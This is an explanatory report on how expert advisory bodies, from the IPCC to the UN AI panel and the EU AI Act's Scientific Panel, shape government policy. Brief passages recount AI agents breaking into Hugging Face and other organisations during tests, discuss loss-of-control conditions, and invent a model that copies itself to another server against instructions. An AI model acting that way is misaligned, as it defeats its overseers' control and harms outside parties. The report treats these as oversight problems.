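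Rimkutė and Haverland conclude that problem-solving was the main use, with some political use as well. The first two rows suggest such a mixture, since 82 per cent agreed with one statement and 70 per cent with the other, so at least half must have agreed with both. Many scientists evidently saw no contradiction between shaping a proposal and giving the department cover for it. However, answers to the second statement tended to correlate with answers about problem-solving, and Rimkutė and Haverland think they had worded it too vaguely. The fourth row is more informative because it concerns something close to influence. More than half of the scientists thought that their presence had affected what the Commission wanted, or that it had no fixed view to begin with.

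Those who replied resembled the full list in gender, academic rank and country, but we don't know whether they were more satisfied than the scientists who ignored three e-mails. Rimkutė and Haverland chose to ask scientists because officials have a reason to hide political uses of research. That is fair, but scientists have a reason to think that they mattered. The committees also work at an early stage, and the Commission may use the same advice quite differently once the European Parliament and national governments start to bargain over the text. A further problem for AI is that only one of the 120 replies came from the department that handled digital policy.

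### Design and political conflict

Researchers have to compare whole policy areas to see whether an advisory body's design affects what governments do. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) drew on two decades of such work to review six areas: whaling, ozone, climate, biodiversity, acid rain in Europe and pollution of the North Sea. They concluded that the design of the scientific committee can make a difference but is "seldom decisive", and that how deeply governments disagree about the problem matters more.

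Scientists reached broad agreement on both ozone and climate, and both had organised scientific advice from early on. The ozone agreements largely worked, but greenhouse gas emissions have risen steadily since governments signed the climate convention in 1992. Biodiversity also suggests that scientific agreement is not enough. Scientists hardly disagreed about how serious the losses were, yet governments took years to create a permanent panel, probably because no powerful state wanted one. The two European agreements, which had fewer members with more in common, did better than the climate and biodiversity ones, and governments followed scientific advice on them more closely over time.

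Six cases are too few to separate these influences, and the review comments on earlier studies rather than analyzing data itself. Even a study of hundreds of agreements would be hard to interpret, because governments decide which bodies to create and may build strong ones for problems they already mean to solve.

Comparing problems that have strong advisory bodies with those that don't could be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that advisory bodies have no effect, and that governments solve 80 per cent of the problems they want to solve and 20 per cent of those they would rather avoid, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that governments create strong bodies for 90 per cent of the problems they want to solve and 10 per cent of the others. They would then solve 74 per cent of the problems with strong bodies and 26 per cent of the rest. Strong bodies would look almost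 three times as successful despite having no effect.

The error can also run in the opposite direction, because governments may insist on elaborate procedures precisely where they distrust each other, as the IPCC's members do. The most careful designs would then coincide with the worst conflicts and look useless even if they helped. "Seldom decisive" may therefore understate or overstate the importance of design. The most convincing evidence would come from a body that changed its rules while the politics around it stayed much the same, but such cases are rare.

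### Four choices in designing a body

The evidence on design is thus better at showing what each choice costs than how much influence it buys.

**Who appoints the experts?** A government that picks its own experts can choose people suited to its question, and it is likely to trust them. Rimkutė and Haverland found no administrative rules restricting whom the European Commission put on its expert groups. But when a government picks the experts, opponents can accuse it of choosing people who would give the answer it wanted. Scientists who organise themselves avoid that charge (Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to do this), but no government has promised to listen to them. In the IPCC, governments nominate candidates and experts select from them. This gives many countries a stake without letting any one of them fill the panel, but it takes time and means that candidates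 are chosen partly for where they come from, as well as for their expertise.

Whether governments use the findings depends partly on who approves the text. If the authors have the final say, they can publish findings that embarrass governments, but governments can ignore those findings more easily. If governments do, they find it harder to disown the result, but they may remove what negotiators most need to know. The IPCC compromises by having government delegates go line by line through only the summary for policymakers. Some researchers want readers to pay more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, which delegates are less likely to have softened. That would recover some of the lost content, but those texts lack the government backing that makes the policymakers' summary worth quoting in a negotiation.

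The IPCC doesn't recommend policies. Its reports instead give governments "a shared set of facts" on which to base negotiations and rules, in the words of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. Countries with opposed interests can agree on facts more easily than on a programme. But facts are hard to separate from recommendations, because some facts are judgements on policies. In the IPCC's fifth round of reports, governments fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Scientists on the Commission's groups help write the policy proposals themselves, so they can influence law more directly but find it harder to stay out of the disputes that follow. One suggestion is for the IPCC to keep assessing the facts and for a separate group, free of government control, to handle the most divisive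 political questions.

**How often does the body report?** Long intervals between reports allow a thorough review, but the findings can arrive too late for a decision. The IPCC has produced six full rounds of reports since 1988, and countries now disagree about its schedule. When delegates from nearly 190 countries met in Hangzhou in early 2025, they agreed on outlines for the three main reports of the seventh round, so that the search for authors could begin, but they left the timeline open, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. Merner (2025), who attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also complained in *Delays and Disagreements* that delegates had weakened scientific language. Delegates were still arguing about the timeline when they met again in Lima, shortly before the COP30 climate conference.

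A faster timetable would help negotiators with a deadline, but it would give authors and reviewers from poorer countries less time to contribute, so the reports could become more salient but somewhat less legitimate. It would also be hard for 190 governments to agree on every sentence if the body reported every few months, because the IPCC's final meeting alone takes a week and the comments before it take much longer.

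## How do international assessments of AI reach governments?

Two expert groups now assess AI for governments around the world. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit Britain hosted in 2023. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both groups work without the line-by-line approval that takes the IPCC a week.

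### From an "IPCC for AI" to two assessments

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They thought politicians needed to understand the technology before trying to regulate it. But the IPCC was an awkward model, because it reviews published research on the climate, which changes over decades, while AI developers release new models every few months and keep much of what they know private.

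At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leaders asked for a shared base of evidence on general-purpose AI. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. The series has remained closely linked to the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

The UN was slower. An advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a scientific basis, according to Minkara, on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. In September 2024, member states promised to create a panel as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote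 the following August.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers, most from universities and research organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members represent more than 30 countries and international organisations. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, review it too. The writers decide which comments to use. If a country's nominee to the panel thinks a sentence about job losses is too gloomy, the nominee can give technical feedback, but the writers may keep the sentence as it is. At an IPCC meeting, a delegate from that country could hold up the sentence until they accepted the wording.

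This protects the text from bargaining, but nobody can claim that governments share ownership of the findings, as the IPCC's defenders claim about its reports. According to its disclaimer, the Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

The list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, though many academics at American universities helped to write or review the report.

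Bengio and colleagues describe the tools available to governments and developers, such as safety tests, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient. They report what researchers know about these safeguards, but neither they nor the advisers endorse any policy, such as making a safeguard mandatory.

The second edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out several topics the first had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. The change made the report more relevant to officials deciding whether to test a new model, and less relevant to privacy regulators.

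### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set the rules for choosing the panel's 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres had to publish an open call for candidates and then recommend a list balanced by region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

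The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Ukraine objected to a Russian on the list). The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did China and Russia.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that its selection had not been transparent. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only issue reports and has no authority to regulate. But Lovelace's main objection was to the UN's involvement in AI governance, and a better report would probably not remove it. Despite these objections, two Americans sit on the panel, the most the rules allow.

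The resolution also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The panel's members first met in March 2026, and over the next three months they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They published their preliminary report on 1 July because they had to present it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI. Delegates had less than a week to read the report before the meeting.

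The resolution doesn't specify how members should reach agreement. The members presented the preliminary report as "a broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Strict unanimity would have been hard to achieve in three months. If each of 40 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of rejecting a given sentence, all of them would accept it only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁰). Broad consensus avoids this problem, but readers can't tell from the disclaimer how many members doubted a particular finding, or who they were.

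The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties would not show that anyone had changed a finding, but a government that disliked one could use them to argue that the process was unfair. The panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, and its preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support.

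### How the two assessments differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Bengio leads the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Approval | The writers decide after technical feedback | The members decide by "broad consensus", without UN review or approval |
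| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in seven areas, excluding military uses |
| Policy advice | No recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Frequency | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular topics |

Governments have more control over who sits on the UN panel than over who writes the Safety Report, but they cannot edit either text. Both groups can therefore publish findings that governments might have deleted at an IPCC meeting.

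The ban on policy advice is harder to keep than it appears from the table. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. It also suggested that national safety institutes could help countries build expertise, and that a global AI fund Guterres had proposed might help pay for development. The panel did not tell governments what to do, but as a UN body calling a UN platform promising, it came close to advocacy, and Lovelace's government could easily read it that way.

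The two groups also made different choices about speed and review. Planning for the second Safety Report ran from February to July 2025, and the report appeared in February 2026 after several rounds of comments. The UN panel took three months and consulted outside experts more widely only afterwards. Its report reached Geneva in time, which the Safety Report's schedule would not have allowed, but fewer people had the chance to find its mistakes.

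### How quickly a report goes out of date

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over *T* months. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles three times in a year and eighteen times in a six-year assessment cycle.

The doubling time is uncertain. The preliminary report cites a study that put it at four to seven months for certain software tasks. The two ends of that range give very different results over a long cycle:

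| Doubling time | After one year | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 doublings, or 8 times longer | 18 doublings, or about 262,000 times longer |
| 7 months | 1.7 doublings, or 3.3 times longer | 10.3 doublings, or about 1,250 times longer |

Suppose that AI systems can complete one-hour tasks on the day a report appears. A year later, they could complete eight-hour tasks at the faster rate, or tasks of a little over three hours at the slower one. After six years, they could complete tasks that take 126 years of full-time work at the faster rate, or about 31 weeks at the slower one. Neither six-year figure is a forecast, since the trend could slow down or speed up before then. But at either rate, a government relying on a six-year-old report would be reading about systems far less capable than the current ones.

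Other measurements give a wider range. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about four times a year. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. An increase from ten minutes to thirty in a year would imply a longer doubling time of about seven and a half months, though the true figure could be shorter because the starting point was under ten minutes.

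Some of this spread comes from the choice of period, and some from how reliably a system has to succeed before researchers count a task as done. The tests are also running out of hard tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. All of these figures concern software, so a health minister can't use them to judge how fast AI is improving at diagnosis.

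Yearly reports are therefore a large improvement on the IPCC's pace, but they still go out of date between editions. At a four-month doubling time, a yearly report is on average six months, or one and a half doublings, old when an official opens it, even if every fact was current on publication day. The UN panel plans its next annual report for May 2027, ten months after the first.

Both groups also issue shorter documents between their full reports. The Safety Report's *First Key Update*, published in 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The UN panel's first thematic brief covered a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident, so its evidence was only half a doubling period old at the fast rate.

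In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long feared would let an AI system escape human control: it has a goal that its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said the incident met all three conditions outside the laboratory. In its brief, the panel was more cautious about the future. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents would stay controllable.

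A brief updates governments on one topic sooner, but the rest of the annual report still goes out of date. Briefs also leave less time for checking, and the panel released its brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready when world leaders gathered in New York. The UN General Assembly lets the panel issue briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary, which gives the panel's members some power over what governments discuss. But governments meet at the Dialogue only once a year, for up to two days, so they may not discuss a brief there until months after its release.

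### What happened after governments received the reports

Both assessments clearly have access to governments. The British and Indian AI ministers wrote forewords to the second Safety Report. On 20 February 2026 Bengio discussed it with the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The UN panel has a guaranteed place on the Dialogue's programme, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

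Access to these assessments may matter most to governments with few experts of their own. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). For an official in a country without such a team, a free assessment from 40 scientists may be the best technical advice available. But governments in such countries have the least power over AI developers, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models.

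The Geneva meeting could not produce strong evidence that governments had taken up the panel's report, because its formal product is a summary that the Dialogue's two co-chairs draft and delegates do not negotiate. Even if the summary quoted the report extensively, that would show only that the co-chairs found it useful. The evidence from Geneva establishes only access, as do the ministers' forewords and discussions of the Safety Report.

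Some citations show uptake by other experts rather than by governments. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, including for the "evidence dilemma", the idea that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. The phrase appears in both reports, which makes it useful for tracing how the idea spread. But Bengio leads or co-leads both groups, so the panel's citations are weak evidence of how far the Safety Report has travelled beyond his own circle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* also lists the 2025 Safety Report among its resources.

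The influence of international assessments is harder to trace in national laws than in UN documents. Legislators can take an idea from an assessment without citing it, and scientists who write international reports may also advise a government directly. Finding the same wording in a statute as in an earlier assessment would be good evidence of influence, if the definition or threshold first appeared in that assessment. General agreement that frontier AI needs testing would not be good evidence, because many people had already called for it.

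### The Bridgetown summit

The best opportunity to look for influence came on 23 November 2026, when Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the end, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted the framework within a year. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, it would include independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, but the closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

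Two months earlier, the UN panel's brief had reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage danger through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Incident reporting and independent scrutiny closely resemble what Guterres asked for. The ideas could easily have reached him through Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat and helped to organise the summit.

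The resemblance is still weak evidence of the panel's influence. The July breach could have led Guterres to the same proposals without the panel, and leading developers were also raising the alarm. Norway and Finland had issued their own call for control of frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. She had an interest in saying so, but her account is no less plausible than one that credits the scientists.

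Incident reporting and independent testing are also such common proposals that a UN framework would probably have included them without the panel's influence, so finding them there is little evidence that the panel influenced it. A draft of the appeal from before 21 September that lacked both measures would be much stronger evidence, especially if a later draft cited the brief.

The panel's influence might be easier to trace through language testing. Another of its thematic papers stressed the value of testing models in local languages, and Vukosi Marivate, a panel member, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Nobody would have got the idea for such tests from the Hugging Face breach. If the eventual framework requires them, there will be a stronger case that the panel influenced it, although developing countries have their own reasons to ask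 for them.

Even a clear link between the brief and the appeal would show influence only on the Secretary-General, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, and not on any government. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the framework. But the United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, so the two countries with the most advanced AI developers had the chance to hear the proposal.

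Governments will have to take a position in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York, must consult them and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Unlike the Geneva summary, that text will need governments' agreement, so it will matter whether it repeats the panel's findings and which governments try to remove them. The UN General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins that September and may also decide whether the panel continues, so the panel's members will be writing their next reports for governments that can close it down.

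## What powers does the European Union give to outside AI experts?

The UN panel can only inform governments, but one group of outside experts in the European Union can oblige officials to respond. Under the AI Act, a Scientific Panel of 60 people may send a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The Commission had earlier tried two looser arrangements, first asking an ethics group for guidelines when there was no AI law to enforce, and later asking independent experts to draft detailed rules for developers.

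### The High-Level Expert Group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, under Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. They came from universities, consumer and digital-rights groups, and companies including Google, IBM, SAP and Zalando. The group could only advise. It published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations that June, and finished in July 2020 with a checklist for organisations to assess their own systems.

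The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Several of these are now law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, include separate articles on human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The act mostly leaves environmental goals to voluntary codes of conduct.

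When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, it said it had derived the requirements from the group's guidelines. That is good evidence that the Commission used the guidelines, but the method of enforcement came from EU product-safety law. Makers of high-risk systems must show that a system conforms before they sell it, as makers of lifts and toys had long been required to do. So the group probably influenced the act's requirements more than their enforcement.

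Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, thought it had given up the most important part of its job. He wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he and Urs Bergmann of Zalando had spent months working out "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. These included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and members from industry then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. Metzinger counted four ethicists among the 52 members and called the result "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

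This is one participant's account of private discussions, but the published text is consistent with it. The guidelines discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns" without calling for a ban on either.

Metzinger later got some of what he wanted. In June 2019 the group recommended banning mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The Act exempts military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It also does not ban models that people cannot control, although it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Members of the European Parliament and campaigners also wanted prohibitions, and the ban on scoring might well have passed without the expert group.

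### The Code of Practice

The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which means large-scale risk specific to such models, but it gives little detail about how. To provide that detail, the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts prepared the code, and developers may use it to show that they comply with the law. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security, the last of which is specific to the most advanced models.

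Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

The list of risks changed considerably during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. The final code singles out four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgement themselves.

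In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The Commission had invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants submitted written comments and attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions through an app and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission's published plan said developers had separate workshops because they were the code's main addressees and would have to follow it. The plan also promised the other participants minutes of the workshops.

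That answer explains why the chairs needed to hear from developers, but not why they should have given others less time. A digital-rights group could read a company's arguments in the minutes, but it couldn't reply during the meeting. It is less clear whether the companies' access changed the text. The drafters may have demoted discrimination because companies objected to it, or because several drafters specialised in catastrophic risk and thought other laws dealt with discrimination better.

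The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on POLITICO's reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

The code's provision on outside evaluators suggests that its drafters had considerable influence over how officials now read the law. The act tells developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and its preamble accepts internal or external testing. The code asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that using external experts to test a very capable model was an obligation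 under the AI Act. She attributed to the act a commitment that appears only in the voluntary code. She may have been speaking loosely to reporters, but if the AI Office reads the law in the same way, the drafters have in effect made external testing mandatory, though the legislators left it optional.

### The 60 members

Unlike the code's drafters, whose work ended when it was published, the Scientific Panel has a permanent place in the act. The European Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed them that September. It did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then, the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied to developers for ten months. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules two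 months later, on 2 August.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows no more than three members from any one country and reserves at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to the nationalities listed on the Commission's page for the panel, 11 of the 60 members, including Bengio, come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

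During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers close relatives, and update it when their circumstances change. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules.

The rule has two gaps. It applies only to current ties, so former employees of a developer can join (Miles Brundage, one of the members, left OpenAI in 2024), and it doesn't stop members from taking a job with a developer after their term ends. It also covers only the expert's own contracts. Some research organisations test models for developers under their own agreements, and it is unclear from the text whether such an agreement disqualifies their staff. A stricter rule could exclude many of the people who have studied frontier models closely, because they did so inside a developer or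 with its help.

### What the panel can ask for

The number of members who must agree depends on what the panel wants to do.

| Action | Members needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public hearing | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20, and a rapporteur | The AI Office may refuse |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office must decide within two weeks, but may take no action |
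| Evaluate a model | None | The Commission decides and may appoint a member to do it |

A **qualified alert** is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's test for systemic risk. The alert must name the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The law presumes that a model meets the systemic-risk test if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer if it has similar capabilities. Designation brings extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

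An alert needs a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so the rule is stricter than the term might suggest. If 40 members vote and split 30 to 10 in favour, the alert fails, although three-quarters of the voters wanted it. If 45 vote, an alert needs the support of 69 per cent of them. Members with full-time jobs elsewhere will miss some votes, and each absence has the same effect as a vote against.

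The regulation offers a way round this. The panel's rules of procedure must provide for voting by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, absent members would help an alert to pass. The regulation leaves that question to the rules of procedure, which the panel can adopt only with the agreement of its secretariat. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so the body that receives the alerts has a say in how the panel votes on them.

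A request for company documents needs the support of only a third of the members but is harder to start. Any members can begin preparing an alert on their own initiative, but only a rapporteur (the member in charge of a particular task) can request documents, and the Commission's side appoints rapporteurs. The rapporteur must convince the AI Office that she can't do the task without the documents and has asked for no more than she needs. The Office weighs her need against the protection of the company's trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

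The pay rules could also discourage alerts. The Commission pays rapporteurs and their helpers for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The panel is free in principle to contradict the Office's priorities, but members who decide for themselves to investigate a model receive only travel expenses.

The Commission holds the power to evaluate models. It can test a model when a company's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint panel members to run the tests. If an appointment would compromise a member's other work for the panel, someone else takes over that work.

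### An invented warning

Suppose Elena Marin, a fictional panel member, is testing a commercial model called Heron in a mock company network. In 6 of 40 trials, Heron copies itself to a second server after she has told it not to. She wants to know whether the developer saw this behavior before release, but she can't tell without the developer's internal test logs. The steps and the two-week limits below come from the regulation, and the other timings are invented.

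| Day | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marin sees the result and starts to prepare an alert | None |
| 7 | The Commission appoints her as rapporteur, with two contributors | None |
| 14 | Twenty members authorise her to ask for the logs | None |
| 28 | She finishes answering the AI Office's questions about her request | None |
| 42 | The Office agrees, and the Commission sends the request | Two weeks from a complete request |
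| 63 | The developer replies | The Commission sets the deadline in its request |
| 70 | Marin signs a declaration on how she will use and protect the logs, and receives them | None |
| 84 | Thirty-one members vote for the alert | None |
| 98 | The AI Office decides to evaluate Heron | Two weeks from a complete alert |

The regulation sets a fixed limit for only 28 of the 98 days. Even those 28 days can become longer, because the AI Office may ask for more information and the two weeks start only once it has received that information. The developer may have released Heron's successor before anyone from the Commission tests Heron.

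Marin could save ten weeks by not asking for the logs. If the panel voted on day 14 based on her experiment alone, the Office would have to decide by day 28. But the only evidence would be 40 trials in a mock network, and the developer could reply that its own tests, which no outsider has seen, don't show the same result.

The logs would strengthen the case, but only Marin and her two contributors may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members who vote for the alert must therefore rely on what those three can tell them without disclosing confidential information. That may be enough if the members trust Marin, but scientists don't usually check each other's claims this way. A member who is unsure has a legitimate reason to abstain, and an abstention counts as a no.

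The Office could also have closed the alert on day 98. The regulation does not explicitly require it to explain that decision, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. If the Office acts on the alert, it first informs the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. Marin or another panel member then advises the Commission on what to do.

The Commission can then demand information from the developer, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a general-purpose model refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The 7 per cent ceiling given in some press reports applies to practices the act bans outright, such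 as social scoring.

### The Advisory Forum and the AI Office's staff

Companies have no seats on the panel, but they do on the larger Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed the same day. The forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's fundamental-rights and cybersecurity agencies and the organisations that write technical standards are permanent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum advises on a wider range of subjects than the panel, including standards and problems in applying the act, but it cannot issue qualified alerts.

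Separating the two bodies addresses one of the complaints about the Code of Practice, since companies now give their views in a body that also includes their critics. But companies can still talk to the AI Office directly, and the Office needs them to. Tom Gordon, who runs OpenAI's European public policy, told POLITICO that his company had worked closely with the EU institutions on how to apply the act and would continue to do so.

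The panel's influence also depends on whether officials have time to act on its advice. The AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models had 37 officials when its powers began in August 2026, tportal reported, fewer than the panel has members. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy but none of AI safety. Some of his staff do have AI safety experience, although developers pay far more than the Commission can. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 but has since left.

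This shortage could increase the panel's influence or reduce it. Officials who lack expertise have more reason to rely on people who have it, as Haas would predict. But 37 people can run only so many investigations, and an alert asks them to start another one within two weeks. They were already busy. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security. A separate set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. (Arab48 says instead that the replies of more than 30 companies concerned safety.)

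The Commission also gets outside expertise from contractors. Before appointing the panel, it hired several specialist organisations, including METR, to help officials notice signs that a model was escaping human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). Contractors answer the questions the Commission pays them to answer, so the main reason to have the panel as well is that it can raise questions the Commission hasn't asked.

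### The meeting on loss of control

The panel faced an early test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. At a conference held alongside the UN General Assembly in September, panel members Moës and Adam Gleave attributed the absence of a major catastrophe to chance or to the models' narrow goals, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Members can give such opinions as individuals, without needing 31 votes from the panel. But those who read a company's confidential files for the panel are not allowed to disclose what they learn, so the best-informed members may be the least free to speak.

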